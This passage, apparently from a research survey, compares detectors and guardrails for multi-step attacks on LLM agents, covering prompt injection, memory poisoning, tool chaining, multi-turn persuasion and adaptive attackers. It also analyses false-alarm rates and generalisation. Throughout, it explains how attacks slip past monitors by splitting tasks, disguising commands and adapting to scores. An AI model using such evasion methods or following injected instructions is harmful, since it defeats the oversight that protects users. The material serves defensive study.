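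Studies differ on how many missed attacks are spread over several steps. *StepGuard* (2026) classified 268 misses by a guard that inspects each tool call before the agent makes it. It attributed 17.5% to risk that built up over several steps and 19.8%, the largest share, to failure to recognise malicious intent. In *TRACE* (2026), which condenses whole trajectories before judging them, most misses involved links between steps. The difference may come from the test cases, or it may arise because TRACE had already caught the attacks that are visible in one step.

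A detector can miss an attack that is spread beyond what it reads. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that a monitor that read an entire session caught nearly all attacks split up within that session, but only about 20% of those split across accounts.

### Detectors against AgentLAB's attacks

*DeepContext* (2026) argues that guardrails such as Llama Guard 4 classify single exchanges well but cannot connect a harmless-looking early turn with a later attack. The results from AgentLAB only partly fit that account. Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, against the two attacks by malicious users. Against the three attacks through the environment, they used a smaller classifier based on the DeBERTa language model, which looks for malicious instructions in tool results.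 The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, without and with the detector for five of the six models:

| Agent's model | Persuasion (Llama Guard) | Tool chaining (Llama Guard) | Objective drifting (DeBERTa) | Task injection (DeBERTa) | Memory poisoning (DeBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 → 73.3 | 96.3 → 48.2 | 92.2 → 25.3 | 93.1 → 6.9 | 48.0 → 41.2 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 → 71.0 | 94.1 → 64.7 | 79.2 → 13.3 | 79.9 → 12.7 | 63.3 → 31.6 |
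| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 → 55.4 | 94.6 → 48.6 | 73.7 → 7.8 | 21.5 → 2.8 | 51.3 → 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 → 46.4 | 95.9 → 49.0 | 15.8 → 15.8 | 43.1 → 13.8 | 67.3 → 55.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 → 24.7 | 73.3 → 46.7 | 5.3 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 38.8 → 32.7 |

Llama Guard barely affected persuasion, but it roughly halved the success of tool chaining against three of these models. This is surprising because a tool chain is supposed to consist of harmless calls. An example from Jiang and colleagues may explain the result. One message in the chain supposedly adds an appendix to a travel plan but contains instructions for making a weapon, so a detector can flag it without reading the other messages. Their persuasion example, by contrast, uses the language of a company audit throughout.

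The content of individual inputs may also explain the DeBERTa results. The printed task injection includes fake system errors and fake user messages, which are typical signs of an injection. Some of the texts used for objective drifting openly contradict the user's instructions. The texts used for memory poisoning, however, look like ordinary preferences. A detector without memory can therefore stop an attack that unfolds over many steps if at least one step looks hostile. Input content does not explain every result, since the same detector halved memory poisoning against GPT-4o.

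None of the attacks had to get past the detector during development. The attacker revised the task injections after seeing the agent's tool calls and reasoning, so the fall from 93.1% to 6.9% applies to text written to persuade Qwen-3, not to avoid a classifier. For memory poisoning, the attacker also had to satisfy a separate judge, GPT-5.1, that rated how covert each text was. This requirement may help explain why the detector was less effective against memory poisoning than against the other two environment attacks on most models.

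The defence results also lack false-alarm rates, so the 6.9% alone does not show that this detector would be usable.

### Filters against STING's conversations

Talokar and colleagues tested two filters on Qwen3-Next, with up to five attack plans for each harmful task. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for injections and jailbreaks, checked the attacker's messages and lowered the AgentHarm score in English by 3.8%. OpenAI's moderation service checked both the attacker's messages and the agent's replies, and lowered the score by 12.5%.

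These changes are relative to the score without a filter, 67.8 out of 100, so the reductions were about 2.6 and 8.5 points. The first is smaller than the original score's margin of error, 4.5 points. In the six other languages, Prompt Guard 2 lowered the score by an average of 0.7%. The moderation service's effect ranged from 2.4% in Telugu to 17.2% in French.

Lack of memory is only one possible reason for the weak results. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect attempts to override a model's instructions, whereas STING's attacker poses as someone with an ordinary job and asks for help with it. Even a version of the classifier that processed the whole conversation might find no such attempt. STING's attacker was not designed to avoid either filter, and one that was might make the filters even less effective.

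Both filters seemed to cause few false alarms. Prompt Guard 2 flagged only two harmless English prompts, and the moderation service lowered scores on harmless tasks by about 1% in two languages and not at all in the others. But each harmless task had only one user message, while an attack could have ten per plan. If the harmless set has 176 prompts, as the harmful one does, Prompt Guard 2's false alarm rate is 1.1% per message. At that rate, it would interrupt about 11% of harmless ten-message conversations, assuming false alarms on different messages are independent.

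### When the attacker adapts to the detector

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had near-zero reported attack success rates in their original tests, which used fixed attacks or weak automated ones. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. In a competition with over 500 participants, people broke every scenario they were given.

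Four of the twelve were detectors that check text separately from the agent's model. These are the results for an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro in the AgentDojo environment:

| Detector | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of an adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
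| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely and was the most resistant to adapted ones, but it cut the agent's completed tasks almost in half. Protect AI reduced completed tasks just as much and stopped far fewer adapted attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that even this limited protection would remain if operators tuned the detectors to an acceptable false-alarm rate. Many of the successful attack texts weren't obviously harmful, so a detector could flag them only by also flagging a lot more harmless text.

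These attacks each gave the agent a single text, so lack of memory does not explain why the detectors failed. An attacker who can get a complete instruction past a detector does not need to spread it over many steps. But the attacker in these tests had considerable advantages, including up to 800 tries per case and access to the detector's scores. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against less sophisticated attackers.

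Later papers draw different conclusions from this result. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recommends combining detectors that work in different ways, because an attacker would have to evade them all at once. But Nasr and colleagues had found that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem, and each added detector raises more false alarms. Two independent detectors that each flag 1% of harmless inputs would flag 63% of harmless 50-step episodes at least once. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers defences that control the agent's actions instead of classifying its inputs. It calls their resistance to strong adaptive attacks an open question and proposes a standard test in which the attacker knows the defence's rules.

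Researchers still test detectors with fixed attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (September 2026) compares Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and other detectors at preset thresholds, and it explicitly excludes attackers who respond to the detector. Results from such tests are best read as an upper limit on protection.

BrowseSafe++, from October 2026, includes an adaptive test, though its attacker adapts to the agent. Chen and colleagues started with injections taken mostly from real websites and allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The original texts succeeded in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent's model. After revision, they succeeded in 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for five other models. Attacker strength may also have mattered in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), where an existing attack program broke 2 of 80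 AgentDojo scenarios and a new adaptive one broke 6, using at most 25 queries, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues also compared how models behave as detectors and as agents. Across 15 models, in 74% of the cases where a model followed an unrevised injection, the same model had flagged that page when its only task was to classify it. A separate check could therefore have stopped many of those failures, but it would also have raised false alarms on harmless pages.

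## How detectors that read the whole trajectory work and where they fail

A detector with memory scores the episode so far instead of only the latest input. Depending on the design, it keeps a few running measurements, the complete log, a compressed state learned by a neural network, or a list of facts such as which approvals exist. Several of these detectors have excellent published results, but mostly on data that is easier than real use and in which attacks are far more common.

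### A running risk score over a conversation

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, use the term Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA) for conversations that become harmful although every exchange looks acceptable. Their framework reads the user's messages and the model's replies, and updates three signals after each turn t:

S₁(t) = 1 − cos(e₀, e_t)

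S₂(t) = Σ_k w_k f(a_k) / Σ_k w_k^max

S₃(t) = −(slope of the refusal rate over recent turns)

S₁ measures drift in topic from e₀ to e_t, which are embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the user's original intent and of a summary of the conversation at turn t. S₂ measures how much the model has disclosed about each person, organisation or place k. The weight w_k grows with the sensitivity of the disclosures, and a_k is the share of k's listed attributes that the model has revealed. With f(a) = a², a nearly complete profile counts for much more than a few scattered facts. S₃ is positive when the model refuses less and less often.

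The program rescales S₁ and S₃ to the range 0 to 1, then takes a weighted sum of the three signals, with default weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. It raises an alarm when the sum reaches the threshold θ. The system can then warn the user, ask for confirmation or end the session.

To test this, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 eight-turn conversations, half of them attacks and half harmless conversations on matching topics. The weighted sum had an AUROC of only 0.60. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, and guessing gives 0.5. With a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, the weighted sum flagged 67% of harmless conversations. It did worst on attacks that gather facts about a person, partly because the harmless counterparts discussed figures such as Marie Curie and contained more recognisable names.

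A learned version, CRA-Net, replaces the sum with a small recurrent network, which processes turns in order and carries a state from one to the next. Its AUROC was 0.993 but fell to 0.829 when the test used paraphrased templates. Another version, CRA-Net DA, is trained to keep the attack type out of its internal state, so that it relies less on features specific to one type. Its AUROC was 0.919 on both tests.

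CRA-Net was less reliable on types of attack it had not been trained on. When trained on two of the original three types and tested on the third, it had an AUROC of 1.000 for attacks that wear down refusals, 0.447 for requests split into fragments, and 0.000 for gathering facts about a person. An AUROC of 0.000 means that it rated every harmless conversation as more likely to be an attack than any of the actual attacks.

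CRA-Net did better on 750 human-written attacks, with an AUROC of 0.919, meaning it usually scored attacks above harmless conversations. But the threshold chosen on synthetic data did not carry over. With that threshold, CRA-Net caught only 21% of the attacks while flagging 2% of harmless conversations.

Mishra and colleagues recommend using ordinary conversations to set the threshold instead. They report that CRA-Net DA then caught every synthetic attack with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. That result is doubtful because their figures show the detector catching 90% of attacks at a threshold of 0.476 and 100% at 0.492, and raising a threshold cannot catch more attacks in the same test. The same increase cut the false alarm rate from 100% to zero, so a slight shift in scores could make the detector unusable.

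All these tests used chat conversations. The framework could treat tool calls as turns, but that version is only a proposal.

### AgentDrift, a dataset with a label on every step

AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic agent trajectories, with 71,024 steps, from email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain label each step as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. Besides the attacked trajectories and 4,000 ordinary ones, there are two kinds designed to expose crude detectors:

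- In 1,500 resisted attacks, the agent reads an injection and refuses to follow it. A detector that reacts to hostile text alone will flag these, although the agent did nothing wrong.
- In 1,500 harmless look-alikes, legitimate content resembles an attack. For example, a colleague asks the agent to forward a report to the company's own audit address.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked Llama 3.3 70B, which had written the trajectories, to review them. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 look-alikes, often because they contained suspicious content, which is the mistake these cases test for. Human reviewers read 1,200 trajectories and judged 99.6% of them correctly labelled.

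### DriftNet, a sequence model over logged steps

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *DriftNet*, trained a detector on this dataset. For each step in a finished log, the detector joins the tool name, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the observation into one text. A sentence encoder whose weights stay fixed during training turns that text into 768 numbers. Four more numbers describe the email and web addresses in the arguments, mainly whether they lie outside the user's known contacts and organisations.

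A three-layer transformer with about 1.8 million trained parameters processes the sequence, so its representation of each step can depend on every other step. One output averages over the steps and gives the probability that the episode contains a successful attack. DriftNet raises an alarm when this probability is at least 0.5. The other output assigns each step one of AgentDrift's four labels, so an investigator can see where the attack entered and which actions to undo.

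In the test, none of the user tasks had appeared in training. Pinjari and Saint-Germain compared DriftNet with a simple classifier that used six features, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious keywords. The table gives the share of trajectories flagged, in per cent:

| Trajectories | Simple classifier | DriftNet |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked: every later step serves the attacker | 90.2 | 99.8 |
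| Attacked: one or two hijacked steps, then recovery | 11.1 | 98.6 |
| Attacked: one hijacked step after a delay | 17.1 | 93.2 |
| Resisted attacks | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmless look-alikes | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| Ordinary tasks | 9.0 | 1.5 |

DriftNet caught 763 of 775 attacks and raised 14 false alarms on 947 other trajectories. It identified the exact injection step in 98.7% of attacked trajectories. In nine of the 12 misses, the observation labelled as the injection contained no readable instruction, so those may be errors in the data. DriftNet assigned probabilities close to 0 or 1 to most of the trajectories it misclassified, so moving the threshold would fix few of these errors.

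Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a classifier on word frequencies, with no information about the order of the steps, and it reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. This stronger baseline casts doubt on Pinjari and Saint-Germain's conclusion that the gain over the simple classifier comes from reading the sequence. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training trajectories but only 5% of attacked ones. Removing digits or names made almost no difference, because many other words also distinguished the two groups.

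The step labels are predictable too. The injection nearly always comes at step 3 in attacks where every later step serves the attacker, and at step 2 in the other two patterns. Someone who knew only the pattern could name the right step in about 95% of AgentDrift's attacked trajectories. DriftNet did somewhat better than that, but its accuracy on these predictable trajectories of only 3 to 11 steps is weak evidence of how well it would find an injection in a long or irregular episode.

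### DreamGuard, a learned state that predicts coming risk

*DreamGuard* checks each tool call before it runs. A frozen language model converts the task, the earlier actions and observations, and the proposed action into embeddings. A recurrent network maintains a fixed-size state and predicts how the proposed action would change it.

From the predicted state, one output estimates the chance that this action does harm, p_haz. Another, p_pre, estimates whether the episode is heading towards harm. During training, the target for p_pre at a step t shortly before the first harmful step t_haz is

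exp(−(t_haz − t − 1) / ρ)

where ρ controls how quickly the target shrinks with distance from the harm. In one example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and then creates a public link. The target is 1 when the agent creates the link and when it moves the file, and lower when it finds the file.

DreamGuard smooths p_pre over time in two ways, with a weighted average of all steps and a plain average of recent ones. It combines these averages with p_haz into a single score, S_t, which is high if any of the three is high. The alarm rule has two thresholds:

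- If p_haz ≥ λ_block, DreamGuard blocks the action.
- Otherwise, if S_t ≥ λ_hold, it holds the action, for example for a closer check.

To set λ_hold, the developers take the highest S_t in each of a set of safe trajectories and choose a threshold that only a small share of these maxima exceed. They set λ_block from p_haz in the same way, but allow a smaller share to exceed it. Using the maximum accounts for false alarms accumulating over an episode, but false alarms stay this rare only if later trajectories resemble those used to set the thresholds.

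DreamGuard trained on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps, and kept the same thresholds on three others:

| Benchmark | Unsafe trajectories flagged | Safe trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a detector that flagged 26 of 27 unsafe trajectories and 1 of 27 safe ones. If the test was that small, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 19%. The measured false-alarm rate on AgentDojo was eight times the SafetyDrift figure.

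DreamGuard has a clearer advantage in speed. It took an average of 25 milliseconds per check, while two guards that consulted a language model took more than five seconds. In a live test with an agent built on GPT-5.1, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73%, the highest of the guards tested, and the agent kept 90% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

### Rebuilding the state that makes an action safe or unsafe

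The same action can be allowed in one episode and forbidden in another. Sending a sales summary to a consultant may be allowed if a manager has approved it, but forbidden if the summary contains customer records. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs office workflows that end in the same action but differ in the facts that decide whether it breaks a rule. The violations arise from ordinary work, so the benchmark measures whether a detector can judge an action in context but not whether it resists an attacker.

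The auditor is a language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main tests. It receives the user's intent, the earlier actions and observations, records from the environment such as approvals and data-sensitivity tags, the proposed action, and the policy. It first works out what content the agent has gathered, where that content is going, who has approved it, and whether the work still matches the user's intent. From this, it decides whether the action would break a rule, and names the rule and the evidence. A verdict of "violation" raises the alarm, so there is no numerical threshold.

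On 100 violations that depend on such facts, a checker that saw only the final action and the policy caught 9%. The auditor caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6% of the matching harmless workflows. Cong and colleagues also measured how many of these violations other guards left unresolved:

| Guard | Violations left unresolved |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% |
| Rules applied to each step | 100% |
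| Rules applied to the history | 92% |
| Language model judging the current action | 67% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons about the trajectory | 39% |

The rules that read the history did little better than those that didn't, because they never worked out facts such as whether an approval was still missing. The gap between 9% and 96% exaggerates how much state reconstruction would help in general, because Cong and colleagues kept only cases where the reconstructed state revealed the violation and no single action did. The auditor also had environment records that the action-only checker lacked, so part of its advantage comes from having more information.

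An audit of a marketing agent in use at an online retailer gives some evidence from outside the benchmark. Over four weeks, only 8% of workflows ended in a visible violation, but the audit reported a 61% rate of unresolved policy risk. The rates differ partly because an agent can put restricted information in a draft that nobody has sent yet. The audit added a median of 0.43 seconds and about $0.0028 per action.

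### What happens when attacks are rare

Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of detectors that read agent trajectories. In the test sets that mixed attacked and normal cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. The share is probably much smaller in real use, so a larger fraction of a detector's alarms would be false at the same error rates.

One of their own detectors combines counts of tool calls with simple measurements, such as the length of the trajectory. On AgentDrift, it has an AUROC of 0.879, catches 77.1% of attacks and wrongly flags 19.2% of other trajectories. Suppose a company runs 10,000 episodes and 2% of them contain a successful attack:

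| | Episodes | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 200 | 154 |
| No successful attack | 9,800 | 1,882 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,036 |

Only 154 of the 2,036 alarms are real. The detector's precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 7.6%, and investigators would face about 12 false alarms for every real one. The same detector had a precision of 80% on Abbasi and colleagues' test set, where half the trajectories contained attacks. Its AUROC and error rates are the same in both cases.

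In general, if π is the share of episodes with an attack,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR is the share of attacks flagged and FPR the share of other episodes flagged. Applying this formula to the published results, with π = 2%, gives:

| Detector and test | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA-Net DA, paraphrased conversations | 90% | 17.5% | 9% |
| DriftNet, AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.5% | 58% |
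| DreamGuard, SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 35% |
| DreamGuard, AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 5% |
| State auditor, LatentRiskBench | 96% | 6% | 25% |

DriftNet has the best results here, but even these imply that more than 40% of its alarms would be false. If one episode in a thousand contained an attack, 94% of its alarms would be false.

These figures can't be used to rank the detectors, because each test used different harmless cases, and the choice of cases greatly affects precision. At a 2% attack rate, Abbasi and colleagues' detector had a precision of 11.7% when all other trajectories were ordinary tasks, and 3.9% when all were harmless look-alikes.

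### New tools and new benchmarks

Agents often gain tools that were not in a detector's training data. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding tool names from detectors they had already trained. A recurrent network that reads the sequence of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936 when all the names were visible and 0.674 when all were hidden. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simple classifier that never used tool names stayed at 0.830, which was worse than the network with names visible but better with names hidden.

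The main cause was that training had never given the network's placeholder for unknown tools a useful value. Hiding a fifth of the tool names at random during training kept false alarms at 5% to 7%, but the AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

DriftNet's design avoids that problem because its sentence encoder can represent an unfamiliar tool name. Its developers had not released the code, so Abbasi and colleagues built their own version. When they left one of AgentDrift's five domains out of training, this version still ranked attacks well, with AUROCs of 0.904 to 0.959. But the alarm threshold no longer worked, as with CRA-Net's human-written attacks. The detector caught only 34.5% of attacks in banking, and its false-alarm rate on web tasks rose from 0.1% to 10.6%.

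The ranking also failed on a different benchmark. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52 on recorded AgentDojo runs, no better than guessing. The rebuilt DriftNet scored 0.48, but the same design reached 0.96 when trained on AgentDojo, so the task was learnable. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, labels and source of trajectories, and the experiment cannot show which difference caused the failure.

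In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector can get a nearly perfect score there by recognising those phrases.

One detector did work on AgentDojo without being trained on either dataset. Meta's AlignmentCheck prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions to judge whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. The model sees no observations, so it cannot recognise an attack by reading the injected text in them. AlignmentCheck's AUROC was 0.93 with either Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 5.5. This suggests that comparing actions with the user's request generalises better than learning what attacks look like in one dataset. The score may be somewhat too high, because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

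AlignmentCheck still raises many false alarms. At a 2% attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo would be 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude. On AgentDrift, with Claude it flagged 31% of trajectories without a successful attack, so its precision at the same attack rate would be 5%.

### Raising an alarm in time

Judging a finished trajectory is easier than stopping an attack, because the evidence includes what the agent did after the injection. In the office example, the assistant reads the supplier's comment at step 2 and emails the customer list at step 5. An alarm at step 4 comes two steps after the injection and one step before the harm. An alarm after the episode can help the company investigate, but it comes too late to stop the email.

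DriftNet's published results are for complete logs, where it can use an email at step 5 as evidence when it labels step 2. Pinjari and Saint-Germain suggest running it after every step on the log so far, but they have not tested this, and it could be less accurate on incomplete logs.

Researchers measure detection delay from the injection to see how long the hostile text went unnoticed, and from when the agent starts to drift to see how many actions it took for the attacker. They also measure the lead time between detection and harm, which shows whether anyone could still prevent the harm.

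*DreamGuard* reports that its detector intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe trajectories on SafetyDrift, with an average lead time of 3.63 steps for successful interventions. The figures for most competing guards are consistent with a set of 31 trajectories, while DreamGuard's are consistent with a set of 27, so the results may not be directly comparable.

On ASSE-Security, where harm usually comes without a long build-up, DreamGuard flagged 34.8% of unsafe trajectories before the harmful step and 77.2% at some point. Because it checks actions before execution, an alarm at the harmful step itself is also in time. The share it could have stopped therefore lies somewhere between those two figures.

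Early alarms are of little use if the detector also raises them on most safe trajectories. One stripped-down version of *DreamGuard* intervened early in 63.0% of unsafe ASSE-Security trajectories, far more than the full version, but it also flagged 92.0% of safe ones. The average lead time, like the mean step of failure, leaves out some episodes. It omits the attacks that the detector missed, which the evasion rate at each step includes.

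For CRA, Mishra and colleagues define time to detection inconsistently, once as the number of turns from the alarm to the attack's labelled onset and once as the number from the alarm to the end of the conversation. By the second definition, CRA-Net's average of 1.83 means an alarm around the sixth of eight turns. The refusal signal S₃ may be slower still. They estimate that it cannot respond until a full window of turns, six by default, has passed since refusals began to decline.

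### Attackers who know the detector

Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included adaptive attackers. It tested Praetor, which compares an agent's tool calls with a model of permitted sequences. Pinjari and Saint-Germain state that nobody has measured how DriftNet performs against an attacker who knows about it. DreamGuard's main results come from existing benchmarks, whose attacks were not designed to evade it. Mishra and colleagues planned tests that insert harmless turns, paraphrase messages or hide names, but these are fixed edits, and an attacker who could observe the score might find better ones.

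Abbasi and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker either, but they did change the length of the injected text, which an attacker controls. In AgentDrift, that change alone cut the share of attacks the recurrent network caught from 68% to zero, and the share the rebuilt DriftNet caught from 80% to 53%. They did not check whether the altered injections would still have misled an agent.

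## How the results compare with single-turn and conversational attacks

Researchers have studied single-turn and conversational attacks on chatbots for longer than attacks that unfold over an agent's episode. Comparing the results can show how much the extra steps help an attacker, but only if the attackers had similar resources and the tests counted similar outcomes. Few published comparisons meet both conditions.

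### What each kind of test counts

| | Single prompt | Conversation with a chatbot | Agent episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | one message, or the best of several | turns, retries and restarts | messages or planted texts, sometimes restarts as well |
| What the attacker knows | nothing about this target | the replies so far, if the attack adapts | the replies, and in many tests the tool calls |
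| What the target remembers | nothing | the conversation, unless the attacker can delete parts of it | its context, along with any files or accounts it has changed |
| What counts as success | usually harmful text | harmful text | a harmful action or its result |

A success rate alone doesn't show how many attempts the attacker was allowed. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots with 10,389 scripted conversations. It counts a script as successful if it works in any of N trials, and reports results for one, five and ten trials. The script is the same in each case, but the rate cannot fall as N increases.

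Judging an agent's actions instead of its text can make an attack look more or less successful. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, point out that an agent can give a safe-sounding reply while weakening an approval rule, or write something harmful without changing anything. Their benchmark puts an agent in a simulated office where it can list, read and write files. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to explain a software release policy and make one harmless edit to it. The user then mentions a deadline, and finally asks the agent to change the requirement for human approval. The attack succeeds if that requirement is gone from the file. The judge compares the file before and after the request and does not see the agent's reply.

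Across nine models, 44.4% of such attacks succeeded. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was the least, at 92.9%. An agent can also get a low rate by doing very little. When GPT-5.3 ran inside the coding tool Codex, only 3.8% of attacks succeeded, but it did less of the harmless work too.

### Single messages and longer attacks on the same agents

*HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) made an early comparison by simulating conversations between users and agents with tools. For two of three published collections of jailbreak prompts, agents built on GPT-4-turbo behaved unsafely more often in a conversation with a malicious user than in response to the single prompt. The exception was a collection published after the model's release. Developers may have trained the model to resist the older prompts, which would make it look safer in a single-prompt test than it is.

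In AgentLAB, Jiang and colleagues compared their task injection with a one-shot attack taken from AgentDojo, in which a fixed message tells the agent to put the attacker's task first. The longer attack had up to five turns, and the attacker could revise its texts. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent:

| Agent's model | One-shot injection | Long-horizon injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9 | 93.1 |
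| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 79.9 |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every rate in the table matches a whole number of successful attacks in 144 cases. If that was the sample size, successful attacks against GPT-5.1 rose from 3 to 31, far too large an increase to be due to chance. Those against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 59 to 62, which could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5's true failure rate could still be about 2%. The one-shot test alone would have made GPT-5.1 look almost as robust as Claude.

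Jiang and colleagues conclude that gradual diversion works better than direct injection. But gradual diversion differs from direct injection in three ways: it uses more texts, links them to the user's task through plausible intermediate actions, and adapts. A single text that the attacker had revised just as often would be a fairer baseline.

Talokar and colleagues compared STING, their simulated malicious user, with the original single prompts from AgentHarm. The table gives AgentHarm scores, which measure how much of a harmful task the agent carried out, on a scale of 0 to 100:

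| Agent's model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 strategies | STING, up to 10 strategies | X-Teaming, up to 5 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |

STING roughly doubled the score for three of the models. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 5.0 points and GPT-5.1's by 9.8 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 to 6 points, so Gemini's gain may be noise.

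STING also had more tries than the single prompt, which had one, and its score for each task is the highest that any of its strategies reached. The best of ten tries will usually beat one try even if the attacks are equally good. Increasing the limit from five strategies to ten added only 3 to 5 points, far less than STING's advantage over the single prompt for Qwen3-Next or DeepSeek-V3.2. This suggests that extra tries don't explain the whole gain, but they could have had most of their effect within the first five strategies. A tester could check this by sending each single prompt ten times and keeping the best score. The agents' replies would have to vary for this to work, and Talokar and colleagues ran most of the models at the setting that makes replies vary least.

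X-Teaming, which other researchers designed for chatbots, also had several tries, yet it scored below the single prompt for every model. Extra tries help little when an attack aims at the wrong outcome. X-Teaming tries to elicit harmful text and may stop once it gets some, even if the agent has barely used its tools. Talokar and colleagues don't compare the two attacks' success rates because each has a different definition of success.

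Another finding about chatbots did not hold for these agents. Earlier studies found that chatbots were easier to jailbreak in languages with little training data. Talokar and colleagues tested three of the agents in seven languages and found no consistent pattern. Urdu and Telugu had the least training data, but they appeared only once among the agents' two most vulnerable languages. The agents completed harmless tasks about equally well in all seven languages, scoring 70 to 79, so poorer performance in some languages does not explain the result.

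### The same harmful tasks in one turn and in several

In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker's goal fixed and changed how the user asked for it. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, contains 365 harmful requests to agents that use a browser, files, a database, a terminal or the note-taking service Notion. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn each request into a script of two to seven messages. About 70% of the scripts add a disguise, such as a harmless name that stands for a harmful command. The rest split the task into parts that look harmless individually.

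The attack success rate rose for all six models, by an average of 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, 27.1 points, and DeepSeek-v3.2 the smallest, 8.8. But DeepSeek-v3.2 had little room for an increase, because about 80% of the single requests already worked against it. Its increase was equal to about 44% of the tasks it had not completed as single requests. For GPT-5.2, where the attack success rate rose by 14 points to 51%, the equivalent figure was about 22%. By that measure, the scripts weakened DeepSeek-v3.2 more than GPT-5.2.

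Each script ran as one conversation, and its messages did not depend on the agent's replies, so the increase can't come from restarting after a failure or from adapting to the agent. It could come from disguising harmful commands with harmless names, which the single requests in this comparison did not do. An agent that overlooks a disguised command in a conversation might also overlook it in a single message.

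Another experiment separates the effect of conversation length from the effect of disguising the attack. Using 70 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Li, Yu and colleagues inserted simple, unrelated tasks between the messages of an attack script. The attack succeeded more often as the number of turns increased, and the increase was larger when they divided the attack itself into more turns. A longer conversation may therefore weaken an agent's resistance even when the extra turns are harmless.

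*Boiling the Frog* gives some support to this idea. Risky requests in the first turn succeeded less often than later ones, and the success rate was highest when the first risky request came between the third and tenth turns. This evidence is weaker because Bisconti and colleagues used different scenarios for different positions, so the later requests may have been easier to get past the agents whatever their position.

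MT-AgentRisk's fixed scripts may underestimate what a responsive attacker could do. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), the attacker uses a cover story suited to the scenario and changes its persuasion tactics during the conversation. This attack was stronger than four earlier ones in the same tests. However, an attack can be less effective in a new environment. Li and colleagues, who developed the tool-chain attack STAC, adapted the MT-AgentRisk method to their own environments as a baseline. Some of the attacks relied on tools that didn't exist there or used the wrong parameters, which lowered the baseline's success rate.

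### Are many turns just many tries?

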